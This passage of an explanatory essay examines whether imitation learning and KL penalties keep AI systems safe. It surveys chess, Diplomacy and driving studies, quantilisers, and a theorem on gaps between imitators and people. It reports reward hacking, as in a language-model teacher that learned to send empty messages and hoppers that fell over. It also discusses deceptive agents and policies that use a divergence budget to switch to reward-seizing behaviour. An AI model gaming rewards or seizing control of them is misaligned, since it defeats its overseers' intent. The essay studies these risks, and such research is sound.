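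A goal-seeker would be harder to remove if it also did something useful. The part of the network that directs attention, for example, makes predictions more accurate, so replacing it with something inert would make them worse. If that part acquired a wider goal, the case for safety would depend much more on Cohen and Hutter's claim about what it would believe. They admit that their argument about training is not conclusive and depends on the network's design.

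The two sides are closer on this than they may appear. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) judge in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that training a language model to predict text is relatively unlikely to produce a deceptive agent, and they hope that tools for inspecting networks can deal with the remaining risk.

### Power that no demonstrator has had

Even a faithful imitator would have to extrapolate if it had near-total power, because its training records contain no one with power over all of humanity. Perhaps no one has taken such power only because no one could. A person who would refuse it and a person who would seize it may leave the same records if neither ever gets the chance. The same difficulty arose in the medical example, where two world models agreed about the original patients but disagreed about the new ones.

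One reply is that a good imitator would never seek a dangerous amount of power, because most people stop long before that point. Someone with $10 million is more likely to invest it safely than to risk it in pursuit of $10 trillion. A critic of the paper found this too optimistic and expected that at least one person in ten would take $10 trillion without other people's consent if they could. An imitator might also gain power without seeking it, if its owners ran many fast copies or put it in charge of essential services.

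Cohen and Hutter's other premise is stronger. Even a tyrant would rarely want everyone dead, including family and friends. The lack of records therefore gives more reason to worry that an imitator would become a tyrant than that it would cause extinction.

Asking the demonstrator for help doesn't remove the problem, because the safety theorem of Cohen and colleagues offers no protection if power would corrupt the demonstrator too. The critic thought imitators would be safe mainly because they would not be extremely powerful. On that view, a builder needs to limit the system's ability and reach as well as imitate people accurately. Conjecture proposes doing both.

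### Learning after training ends

A person in a new job keeps learning for months or years. *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that imitation can't reproduce this process. Suppose an imitator watches another program learn the video game Breakout by reinforcement learning, from random play to expertise over a million rounds. The builder then freezes the imitator's parameters. The imitator may be able to copy the other program's play at any stage it saw. But to copy the learning, it would have to work out what millions of changes to the other program's parameters would produce, without changing its own.

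An ideal imitator that considered every possible program could imitate the result of a long learning process, because the learning program would be among them. Byrnes thinks that no practical network could, and that the only realistic way to find out what millions of learning steps produce is to run them. A system that runs them is no longer learning only by imitation. By the same reasoning, a language model might imitate a person before and after a month of studying some branch of mathematics, but not someone's years of developing a field that its training text never mentions.

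Commenters objected that a model can write notes to itself and build on them later. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which developers remove all traces of linear algebra from a model's training text and then give the trained model a textbook on it. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail to develop the subject further because its parameters would not change as it read, so it would have to make sense of the unfamiliar textbook afresh, in a limited number of processing steps, for every word it wrote. Nobody has run the experiment, and one commenter still thought that reinforcement learning might teach a model to write notes that it could absorb quickly.

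If Byrnes is right, a builder who wants the system to keep learning has to add a process other than imitation, and Cohen and Hutter's argument doesn't cover the resulting system. For example, a system might imitate Pac-Man players who always spare the ghosts. If it then keeps learning from its score, it will probably start eating them, because that earns points. The builder could instead freeze the system and update it only with new records of what people have learned. It would remain an imitator, but it could not develop a new field before people did.

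Some methods of continued learning change a model less than others. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) combines gradual changes to a model's parameters with faster changes to the text it works from. The resulting models had up to 70% less KL divergence from the original model than models trained by reinforcement learning alone. This is encouraging, but even a small divergence can allow rare, harmful actions.

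### Predicting the wrong author

Cohen and Hutter assume that the demonstrator is human, but some of the text that a language model learns from comes from other AI systems. Hubinger and colleagues point out that asking a model for exceptionally good work can make it more likely to imitate an AI author. An exceptionally strong game of chess was probably played by humans in 1990, but by 2022 it was almost certainly played by a computer. In one of their tests, a version of GPT-3.5 wrote an article about the future of AI that ended by attributing the article to an AI writer. The model's later training may have made it more likely to add such a statement.

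The danger they have in mind is that a model might predict what a malicious superintelligence would write. Let *r* be the probability, before the request, that the model gives to such an AI being at work, and *u* the probability that people would otherwise produce the requested text. If the AI would certainly produce it, then

$$P(\text{AI wrote it})=\frac{r}{r+(1-r)\,u}$$

If *r* is one in a thousand and people would produce the text one time in ten, the probability that an AI wrote it is about 1%. That probability rises to about 50% if people would produce the text one time in a thousand, and to 99.9% if they would do so one time in a million. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of asking for a complete solution to the alignment problem that appears within a year. People are so unlikely to manage this that the model may assign a higher probability to manipulation by an AI than to human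 success.

A model that imitates a malicious superintelligence can be dangerous without being superintelligent itself. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who tries to do exactly what a malicious superintelligence would do, and whose advice no one should trust. A poor imitation might still be far less dangerous than the real thing, so the risk depends partly on the model's ability.

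Developers could try to remove all AI-written text from the training data, but they might miss some, and an AI could also have persuaded people to write what it wanted. Developers could also describe a world in which a disaster has halted AI development, making a human author more likely, but this can't rule out an AI that existed before the disaster and is faking the evidence of it. The simplest remedy that Hubinger and colleagues discuss is to request only work that people would be likely to produce. This is close to Conjecture's human range, though their reason for it is unrelated to whether people can predict the system.

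This problem also weakens Cohen and Hutter's answer to Branwen, which relied on a human author not knowing how to take over the world. The problem matters much less for an imitator trained only on records of known people, such as the program that copies a driver.

### Language models after reinforcement learning

Cohen and Hutter's argument fits a language model best before reinforcement learning. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all the leading language models as reinforcement-learning agents that a KL penalty keeps close to a predictive base policy, and shows that the penalty can fail to restrain them.

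Reinforcement learning weakens each of the three answers examined above. Krueger's unlimited planner fits the records worse than the human one only because they show human restraint, but rewarding results may favour relentless effort. An agent that runs code and sees what happens has direct evidence that its choices affect things outside its own calculation. If a goal-seeking part helps to earn reward, training may strengthen it instead of removing it. The persona selection model gives some reason to think human restraint may partly survive, but Cohen and Hutter's argument does not guarantee this.

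Cohen and Hutter think competent long-term planners trained by reinforcement learning are dangerous, and they want regulators to restrict them without placing the same burden on imitators. A regulator who followed this advice would have to check how developers trained a system after the imitation stage, and check again whenever they retrained it. Even a little retraining can matter, as it did for the chess imitator Maia-2.

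## Improving on human performance while staying close to it

An accurate imitator makes the mistakes people make. To get better results, developers can have the system maximise a score minus a penalty for departing from what people would do. Developers already train language models with such a penalty. Researchers have studied this method in more detail in chess, the board game Diplomacy and simulated driving, where they can measure how well a program performs and how closely its behaviour resembles people's.

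### The penalty rule

Let β(*a*) be the probability that people take action *a* in a given situation. Let *v*(*a*) be the action's value, meaning the score the system expects if it takes that action, and let λ be a positive number that sets the price of departing from human behaviour. The system looks for the policy π that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,v(a)\;-\;\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)$$

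Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the best policy from one fact, that KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Start with a candidate:

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\beta(a)\,e^{v(a)/\lambda}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_a \beta(a)\,e^{v(a)/\lambda}$$

Dividing by *Z* makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives *v*(*a*) = λ ln(π\*(*a*)/β(*a*)) + λ ln *Z*. Substituting this for *v*(*a*) in the original expression turns it into

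$$\lambda\ln Z-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only if π equals the candidate. The best policy therefore gives each action a probability proportional to its human probability times exp(*v*/λ). Physicists know this form as the Boltzmann distribution. Dymetman notes that control theorists had derived it by 2007 and that researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it later.

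Suppose people choose among three actions with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the actions' values are 0, 1 and 2. With λ = 1, the rule multiplies the human probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which gives 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37, and then divides each result by their sum, 1.75. With λ = 0.2, the multipliers are 1, 148 and about 22,000.

| | Value 0 | Value 1 | Value 2 | Average value | Divergence from people |
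|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0 |
| λ = 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| λ = 0.2 | 0.0006 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1.97 | 2.79 |

At λ = 1 the system more than doubles the average value and still takes the most common human action more often than any other. At λ = 0.2 it almost always takes the action that people take one time in twenty. In general, the system becomes more likely to take a rarer action than one people choose *n* times as often once the rarer action's value is higher by more than λ ln *n*. Even for an action a million times rarer, that margin is only 13.8λ, so the choice of λ and the accuracy of the values both matter a great deal.

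The penalty limits the system's total departure from human behaviour. The system could copy people exactly and incur no penalty, so it will never choose a penalty larger than the value it gains over copying. Its divergence from people therefore can't exceed that gain divided by λ, the weight on the penalty.

### Chess

The Maia programs are ready-made models of human play. The nine original versions each cover a band of 100 rating points, from 1100 upwards. McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained each one on 12 million games to predict both the next move and who would win.

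Maia's developers tested each program on about 500,000 positions per rating band, leaving out openings, which many players memorise, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. The best version of the engine Stockfish matched at most 41% of human moves in any band, and the best version of Leela, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design, matched at most 46%. The paper lists the best results of five Maia versions, which ranged from 50.8% to 52.9%. All the Maia versions predicted bad moves less accurately than good ones, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to foresee errors. *Maia-2* (2024) reports the same pattern for the later version, which adjusts to both players' ratings.

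When McIlroy-Young and colleagues added a search through future moves, Maia's accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, found that search could improve the predictions if it stayed close enough to the human model. They used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores one line of play at a time. At each step along the line, it picks the move with the highest total of

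$$Q(a)+c\,\beta(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{n(a)+1}$$

Here *Q*(*a*) is the average result of the lines that began with move *a*, *n*(*a*) is how often the search has tried that move, and *N* is the total number of tries. The network evaluates the position at the end of each line, and the program updates the averages. After 50 lines, the program plays each move with probability equal to its share of the tries. Because the second term is proportional to β, a move that people rarely play gets few tries unless its results are good. The constant *c* has roughly the same effect as λ, since increasing it keeps the program closer to the human model and gives the average results less influence.

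The percentages of human moves that three Maia versions predicted correctly, each for players of its own rating, were as follows:

| | No search | *c* = 10 | *c* = 5 | *c* = 2 | *c* = 1 | *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating 1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| Rating 1500 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
| Rating 1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |

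Adding a little search improved predictions of human moves, especially those of the strongest players, who presumably calculate more. It also made the programs much stronger. Some settings won more than 90% of games against the network without search and still predicted human moves better than that network did. In Go, search raised the prediction accuracy of a network trained on professional games from 57.8% to 58.5%.

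Part of this gain was only catching up with people. Jacob and colleagues report that the 1900 version of Maia played hundreds of rating points below the people it imitated in all but the fastest games. A network that picks moves without looking ahead can't fully imitate people who do, so some planning can bring it closer to them.

People also think longer about some moves than others. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a program that predicts how long a person would spend on each move and searches in proportion. In an online study of 7,483 games against 2,412 people, the version with this search differed in strength from its opponents by an average of 49 rating points, a gap at which the stronger player scores about 57% of the points. It roughly matched opponents rated 2500, although it was trained only on human games. However,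 search raised its accuracy at predicting human moves only from 55.7% to 55.9%. Maia-3 later reached 57.1% without search and, as Monroe and colleagues point out, with fewer than a quarter of Allie's parameters.

Search still seems to matter for predicting the best players' moves. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) takes the 16 moves that Maia-3 rates most probable, scores them with Stockfish, and trains a small network to adjust Maia-3's probabilities using those scores. For blitz games by players rated above 3000, prediction accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. The improvement was largest where Maia-3's top-ranked move was a tactical mistake that the player had avoided. Gains were tiny for players rated below 2800, but Carlson supplied engine scores for few of those positions, so this doesn't show that weaker players don't calculate.

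Carlson also found that, in the unfiltered and supposedly human data for ratings above 3000, at least 76% of the positions came from accounts that Lichess lists as computer programs or has flagged for breaking its rules. An imitator trained on those games would have stayed close to chess engines while its builders believed it was staying close to people. Carlson removed these accounts, which left only 105 players in the test data for that level.

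### Diplomacy

A Diplomacy player needs other players' help, so a program playing the game has to consider what they expect of it, which a chess program can ignore. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They give orders to their units at the same time, and a unit can support another player's attack or defence. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

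In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a program that trains against copies of itself can in principle learn a strategy that won't lose on average to anyone. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, explain why this guarantee disappears once players have to cooperate. There may be countless workable conventions, and the copies can settle on one that no human uses. If the copies could send each other messages, they would almost certainly not end up speaking English. An earlier self-play program called DORA was superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy but played the full game badly with anyone except its own copies. Starting from a model that imitated humans helped only somewhat, because the program drifted away from human play as training continued.

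Jacob and colleagues designed a planning method, piKL-hedge, that keeps human conventions in view. On each turn it does the following:

1. An imitator trained on human games proposes up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player.
2. Every simulated player picks one of its sets at random, according to its current policy.
3. A second network, also trained on human games, estimates how well each player would have done with each of its own sets, given what the others picked. The program keeps a running average of these estimates, *Q*.
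4. Each simulated player adopts a new policy, and steps 2 to 4 repeat many times.

Bakhtin and colleagues write the policy in step 4 as

$$\pi(a)\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(a)+\lambda\ln\beta(a)}{\kappa+\lambda}\right)$$

where κ shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on. Once κ is negligible, this is the penalty rule again, β(*a*) times exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ). The difference from the three-action example is that an action's value now depends on what the other players do, and the program assumes that they too stay close to human play.

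With λ = 0.1, the program predicted human orders as accurately as the imitator did and scored 1.4 times as much when playing against six copies of the imitator. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than the same kind of search without a penalty and also predicted people better. This mild penalty improved results because a player who expects others to behave like people plans better when some of them do.

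Bakhtin and colleagues then used this planning in self-play training to produce two versions of a program called Diplodocus. They assumed that some players stick closely to human habits while others mostly play to win, so the program draws a different λ for each simulated player in each round, from 0.0001 to 0.1. For its own move it uses the lowest value in this range, except on the first turn. This makes the penalty on its own choice very weak. At λ = 0.0001, once the rounds have settled, an advantage of a tenth of a percentage point in the expected score multiplies an action's odds by about 22,000. Bakhtin and colleagues attribute the program's success to a realistic model of the other players and to accurate estimates of how games continue among strong, human-like players.

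They tested the programs in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had six people and one program, and the people knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. An equal share of the score among the seven players would be 14.3%. The table gives ranks among the 43 participants who played at least five games, with one standard error for each average score.

| | Rank | Average score | Games |
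|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| Highest-ranked person | 2 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| BRBot, trained to beat imitators | 6 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| DORA, self-play only | 32 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even than BRBot, but its advantage over DORA is clear. Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which program was which, and each chose one of the two Diplodocus versions as the program they would most like to cooperate with.

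Meta's next program, Cicero, combined a language model with planning of this kind to play the full version of the game, in which players negotiate in writing. Meta's team reported in *Science* in 2022 that across 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

### Driving

Drivers also rely on conventions. Copies of a self-taught program could all drive on the left in a country that drives on the right, or pass within a few centimetres of one another, without crashing, but they could then crash when they encountered human drivers. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained programs in a simulator built from traffic recorded by Waymo's vehicles. A program earned one point only for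 reaching its destination, and the simulator removed it if it crashed or left the road. One version also received a small penalty for acting differently from a program trained to imitate just 30 minutes of human driving.

When copies of the same program controlled every vehicle in the 200 training scenes, the penalty seemed to matter little. Both versions reached their destination 93% of the time, with collisions in 3% of cases for the version with the penalty and 4% for the one without. The difference appeared when the researchers put a single program among recorded human drivers in 10,000 new scenes:

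| | Reached its destination | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator alone | 44% | 14% | 19% |
| Self-play alone | 67% | 27% | 7% |
| Self-play with the penalty | 76% | 15% | 9% |

Self-play training made the program far more successful than the imitator, and the penalty nearly halved collisions compared with self-play alone. On the training scenes, the penalty also brought the program's path 60% closer to the human driver's, but lowered the success rate by about one percentage point. A 15% collision rate is far too high for a real road.

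Two years later, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) used a much faster simulator to give each program the equivalent of about 63 years of self-play. The paper counted only collisions that were the program's fault, since recorded drivers can't brake and sometimes run into it from behind. Programs trained by self-play alone caused a collision in 2.1% of new scenes. With a penalty based on 30 minutes of human driving, the rate was 0.7%, and it was no lower with 30 hours. With only ten minutes, the program completed fewer journeys safely than it did with no human data.

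The remaining crashes were also less severe. With the penalty, 2% of at-fault collisions changed the vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 23% without it. The risk of serious injury starts to climb at roughly that change in speed. The program also kept a greater distance, gave way at junctions and took an average of 64 time steps to finish a scene, compared with 38 for self-play alone. Cornelisse and colleagues describe this as a partial shift from optimising towards satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for settling for what is good enough. However, the penalty also raised the share of scenes in which the program left the road from 0.6% to 1.4%.

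SMART, an imitator trained on 52 days of recorded driving, was the most human-like program but not the safest. It scored 0.755 on a standard measure of realism, compared with 0.725 for self-play with the penalty and 0.680 for self-play alone. It caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes, more than twice the rate for self-play with the penalty.

Both driving studies measure the divergence in the opposite direction from the penalty rule, as *D*<sub>KL</sub>(β‖π). This version penalizes the program for neglecting actions that people take. In the three-action example with λ = 0.2, it would give probabilities of about 0.07, 0.05 and 0.88, so common human actions keep much more of their probability than under the original rule. But it no longer rules out actions that people never take. If people chose the first two actions 75% and 25% of the time and never chose the third, the original rule would give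 the third a probability of zero, and this one would give it 0.875. Jacob and colleagues, whose chess search implicitly uses the same direction as the driving studies, found that the choice made little difference to their results. It matters to a builder who wants to guarantee that a system never does what no person would do, because only the original rule provides that guarantee.

### Resemblance and predictability

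In its original direction, the penalty is directly related to predictability. Suppose an observer knows exactly how people behave and predicts that the system will behave the same way. Under the loss used to train an imitator, the observer's average loss will exceed that of someone who knows the system's true policy by *D*<sub>KL</sub>(π‖β), the quantity in the penalty. In the example with λ = 1, the excess is 0.25, so the observer typically gives the system's action about 78% of the probability that someone who knows the policy would give it. With λ = 0.2, that share drops to 6%.

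Real observers know human behaviour only roughly, and none of these experiments asked anyone to predict what a program would do. The accuracy figures in chess and Diplomacy measure how well programs predict people. The realism scores and distances in driving measure how closely the programs' driving resembles people's. Allie's rating gap measures how closely its ability matches its opponent's. The Diplomacy tournament measured how well programs do among people, which depends on anticipating the other players as well as on being easy to anticipate. The experts' preference for Diplodocus as a partner comes closest to showing that people found a program easier to anticipate, but there were only three experts.

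In the driving experiments, the recorded drivers follow their old paths whatever the program does, so a lower collision rate means that the program fits in better with human drivers, not that they can anticipate it. Cornelisse and Vinitsky suggest having people drive alongside the programs in virtual reality. Researchers could then test whether people can anticipate the programs by pausing the simulation now and then to ask what the other car is about to do.

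The experiments show that a small departure from human behaviour can greatly improve performance, at least where the score is reliable and human records cover most of what the system will meet. In chess, the score is reliable because winning is exactly what a player wants, and Maia had millions of games to learn from. In driving, half an hour of records may have been enough partly because most traffic is routine. The programs with the penalty had an at-fault collision rate of about 0.7%, but this rose to between 2.1% and 2.8% in the 200 most difficult scenes. The builder of a pharmacist's assistant would have plenty of records of ordinary prescriptions but few of dangerous ones, and would have no score as reliable as winning is in chess.

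## When an optimiser exploits gaps in its model of human behaviour

A KL penalty limits a system's average departure from human behaviour, but it doesn't cap how much more often the system does any one harmful thing. A quantiliser has such a cap. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, the later name of the Singularity Institute), proposed it in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced and summarised. It chooses an action as follows:

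1. Rank the actions from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Go down the list, adding up the actions' probabilities under the base policy β, until the total reaches *q*. Count only part of the last action if necessary.
3. Pick one of the counted actions at random, in proportion to the probability counted for each.

In the earlier example, the three actions have human probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and values of 0, 1 and 2. With *q* = 0.1, the quantiliser samples from the highest-value 10% of the human probability, which is all 0.05 of the best action and 0.05 of the next best, so it takes each of them half the time. The average value rises from 0.35 to 1.5.

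The third step divides each counted probability by *q*, so no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was. If *h*(*a*) is the expected harm from action *a*, and is never negative, then

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,h(a)\;\le\;\sum_a \frac{\beta(a)}{q}\,h(a)\;=\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a \beta(a)\,h(a)$$

If the base policy causes a disaster once in 10,000 choices, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 will cause it at most once in 1,000, even if nobody knows in advance which actions lead to it. A limit on KL divergence gives a much weaker guarantee. The quantiliser's divergence from the base policy is at most ln 10, or about 2.30, but another policy with a divergence of 2.30 could cause the same disaster 32% of the time.

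The guarantee covers a single choice. A quantiliser that chooses afresh at every step can multiply a sequence's probability by 1/*q* each time, or by 100,000 over five steps with *q* = 0.1. According to MIRI's summary, ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. A builder could have the quantiliser rank whole plans instead, but would then need a probability for every plan.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, warns that lowering *q* is tempting because it seems to improve performance, but the risk grows as *q* falls, possibly until a sudden failure. It also objects that a quantiliser has no special reason to keep quantilising when it modifies itself or builds a successor. MIRI's partial answer is that a quantiliser will seldom hand decisions to a maximiser if its base policy hardly ever does.

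*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In one, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, although the real aim was to stay up and travel. A reinforcement-learning agent leaned until it fell over. Quantilisers did better than such agents at the real aim in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation with the hopping robot, but did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks.

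Carey also showed that the guarantee depends on what the score leaves out. It holds if the score omits only costs that the demonstrators mostly avoid. If the score might also omit benefits of unlimited size, only imitation has a guarantee, because a quantiliser may discard the actions that bring those benefits. Training a quantiliser is also an open problem, according to a researcher working on risk-averse AI in a comment thread on Forethought's newsletter.

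All of this assumes that the base policy is safe. Suppose people cause a disaster once in a million choices, but a learned model of them causes it once in a thousand. A 0.1-quantiliser based on the people would cause it at most once in 100,000 choices, but one based on the model might cause it once in a hundred.

### Close to the model but far from the people

Builders never have the human policy itself, only an imitator trained on records of it. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues examined what staying close to the imitator guarantees about staying close to the people, and they began with a two-line counterexample. Put in terms of driving, suppose a driver never turns onto the pavement, the imitator does so 1% of the time, and the new system copies the imitator exactly. Then

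$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{system}\,\|\,\text{imitator})=0,\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{driver}\,\|\,\text{imitator})=-\ln 0.99\approx 0.01$$

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{system}\,\|\,\text{driver})=\infty$$

The penalty limits the system's divergence from the imitator, and training reduces the driver's divergence from the imitator. Neither limits the system's divergence from the driver, which is what the builder cares about. Reward makes this worse. If turning onto the pavement scores highly and the imitator gives it a 1% probability, a system that always does it diverges from the imitator by only ln 100, or about 4.6.

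### Why new situations weaken the limit

The paper's main theorem shows that such gaps are unavoidable for an ideal Bayesian imitator whose candidate models include every possible program, a method called Solomonoff induction. The method initially favours shorter programs, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length.

Let *E* be an event that has never happened before, such as the first snow that a driving system meets. Write *K* for the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies something. The proof goes as follows:

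1. Take any program that predicts people and add an instruction. Until *E* happens, the new program predicts as before. Afterwards, it searches for a policy that scores above some target, which can be just below the maximum, and predicts that policy's actions.
2. The addition takes Δ = *K*(*E*) + *K*(*U*) + *K*(*s*) + *d* bits, where *U* is the scoring rule, *s* is a number that tells the search when to stop, and *d* is a small constant for the code of the search itself. The new program's starting weight is therefore at least 2<sup>−Δ</sup> times the old one's.
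3. Until *E* happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no record of human behaviour can change their relative weights.
4. Every program has a modified twin like this. When *E* happens, the twins together hold at least a 2<sup>−Δ</sup> share of the total weight, and they all predict the high-scoring policy.
5. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of that policy's actions at least 2<sup>−Δ</sup> times the probability that the policy itself gives it. So the policy's KL divergence from the imitator is at most Δ bits, where one bit is ln 2, or about 0.69 of the natural-logarithm units used so far.

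Δ does not depend on how the demonstrators behave or on how long the policy runs after *E*. Records of people going home at five can show that a model predicting relentless work is wrong, but if they all predate the first snow, they cannot reveal a model whose predictions go wrong only after it.

A high-scoring policy is not necessarily harmful. Cohen and colleagues have in mind a case where only unsafe strategies, such as taking control of the reward signal, can bring a flawed score close to its maximum, and where the system is clever enough to find them.

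A limit that appears to require almost perfect imitation can still let the system switch to another policy. Suppose the builders allow a total divergence of 50 bits over a million actions, an average of 0.00005 bits per action. The system can copy the imitator for 900,000 actions without using any of the 50 bits, wait for something new to happen, and then use them all to switch. The new policy's first actions add a lot of divergence because the imitator assigned them low probability. Later ones add little, because the imitator updates on what has already happened and assigns higher probability to more of the same.

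Fifty bits is enough for any course of action that the imitator gives a probability of at least one in 2<sup>50</sup>, or about one in 10<sup>15</sup>. Fifty bits is about six typed characters, so the added instruction would take more than fifty bits in an ordinary programming language. Nobody knows how many bits a dangerous plan would require if the imitator were a real network.

### Why more data helps slowly

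In the theorem, more records help only because they use up the simple events. After a winter of driving, for example, snow is no longer new, and the next new event takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest new event in the second month of a person's life with the simplest one in the past month. They proved that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so it eventually falls below even the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of steps.

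The proof uses step numbers as its events. However many steps have passed, some later step number has a very short description, such as 10 to the power of 10<sup>10</sup>. This argument is weaker for a real machine, which will stop working long before it reaches that step. The more practical argument is that self-driving cars keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Another measure of distance would not necessarily help. Cohen and colleagues considered total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. With a limit of 0.1, a system could take a high-scoring action 10% of the time even if no person ever takes it and the model of people is perfect. In that case, a limit on KL divergence would at least rule the action out.

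### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher in written conversations, to test whether the theory is relevant to real networks. The base policy was Mixtral-8x7B before any assistant training, and the same model played the student. A separate program rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that rating was the teacher's reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens, the fragments of text that a language model produces.

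The usual fixed penalty per token was hard to tune. Once the teacher found a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the teacher from learning at all. The researchers therefore limited the teacher's total divergence over the whole conversation to either 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits). They reported three training runs with each limit. They discarded a fourth run with the smaller limit because that teacher had not learned to earn much reward.

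With a budget of 20, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student tended to reply with empty messages too, which the rating program scored as neutral, worth 0.5. Because empty messages are short, many of these rewards fit into one conversation, and the teacher switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. It used most of its budget in the first few turns, and after that, sending empty messages used almost none. With a budget of 10, it moved towards the same pattern but couldn't keep to it as reliably.

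GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. It usually preferred the teacher that had moved less far from the base model:

| | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, against budget 10 | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model, against budget 20 | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| Budget 10, against budget 20 | 82.3% | 85.7% |

The silent teacher is easy to predict after watching it, but someone who knew only how human teachers behave, and that this one had to stay close to a model of human text, would be unlikely to expect its silence.

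Lengthening the conversations to 512 tokens without raising the budget halved the divergence allowed per token. But the share of the teacher's turns that were empty stayed about the same with a budget of 10 and rose with a budget of 20. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

They also argue that the teacher's behaviour had moved further from that of real people than from that of the base model. A budget of 10 lets a system settle on behaviour that the base model shows about once in 22,000 conversations. They find it implausible that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. This is a judgement, not a measurement, and the model's training text may well have included broken transcripts with empty turns.

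The experiment supports most of the steps in the argument. The imitator gave some probability to behaviour its demonstrators would hardly ever show, the behaviour was simple, and reinforcement learning found and amplified it. The experiment does not test the claim that policies with nearly the highest possible reward are generally simple to describe, because silence was simple for reasons other than being optimal. Mixtral is also not an ideal Bayesian imitator, and the trained system was not capable of anything like taking control of its reward. Cohen and colleagues call the outcome bad but not catastrophic.

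### A base policy that asks for help

Their remedy is to replace the ordinary imitator with the one that asks the demonstrator when its leading models disagree. As long as the correct model of the demonstrator is among the leading ones, this cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\text{cautious imitator})\;\ge\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\text{demonstrator})$$

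Any system that is within budget when measured against the cautious imitator is therefore also within budget when measured against the person. If the person would never do something, the system can't do it, however large its budget. The paper describes this change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

The drawback is that the system can't always act. Where the leading models' predictions differ, the cautious imitator's probabilities may add up to only 0.8, and any policy that always acts then has a divergence of at least ln(1/0.8), or 0.22. A hundred such steps would exceed the larger budget in the Mixtral experiment. The system therefore needs to be allowed not to choose, and ideally a person would choose instead.

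The system asks questions less and less often, but the theorem behind this allows a slow decline. It requires only that the cubes of the asking probabilities have a finite sum, so the probability could fall just slightly faster than one over the cube root of the number of decisions. At the millionth decision, such a system would still ask almost 1% of the time. By then it would have asked up to about 15,000 questions, which would take 500 hours to answer at two minutes each. Many would concern situations new to the system, and some may be new to the person answering.

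No one has built the cautious imitator, and Cohen and colleagues know of no leading language model trained in a way that approximates it. Where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse training several imitators as a substitute unless there is a strong argument that the imitators cover all the plausible models. They also accept that the method limits performance. A system held this close to what researchers would do may never find a malaria cure that depends on steps no researcher would take. Cohen and colleagues hope for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

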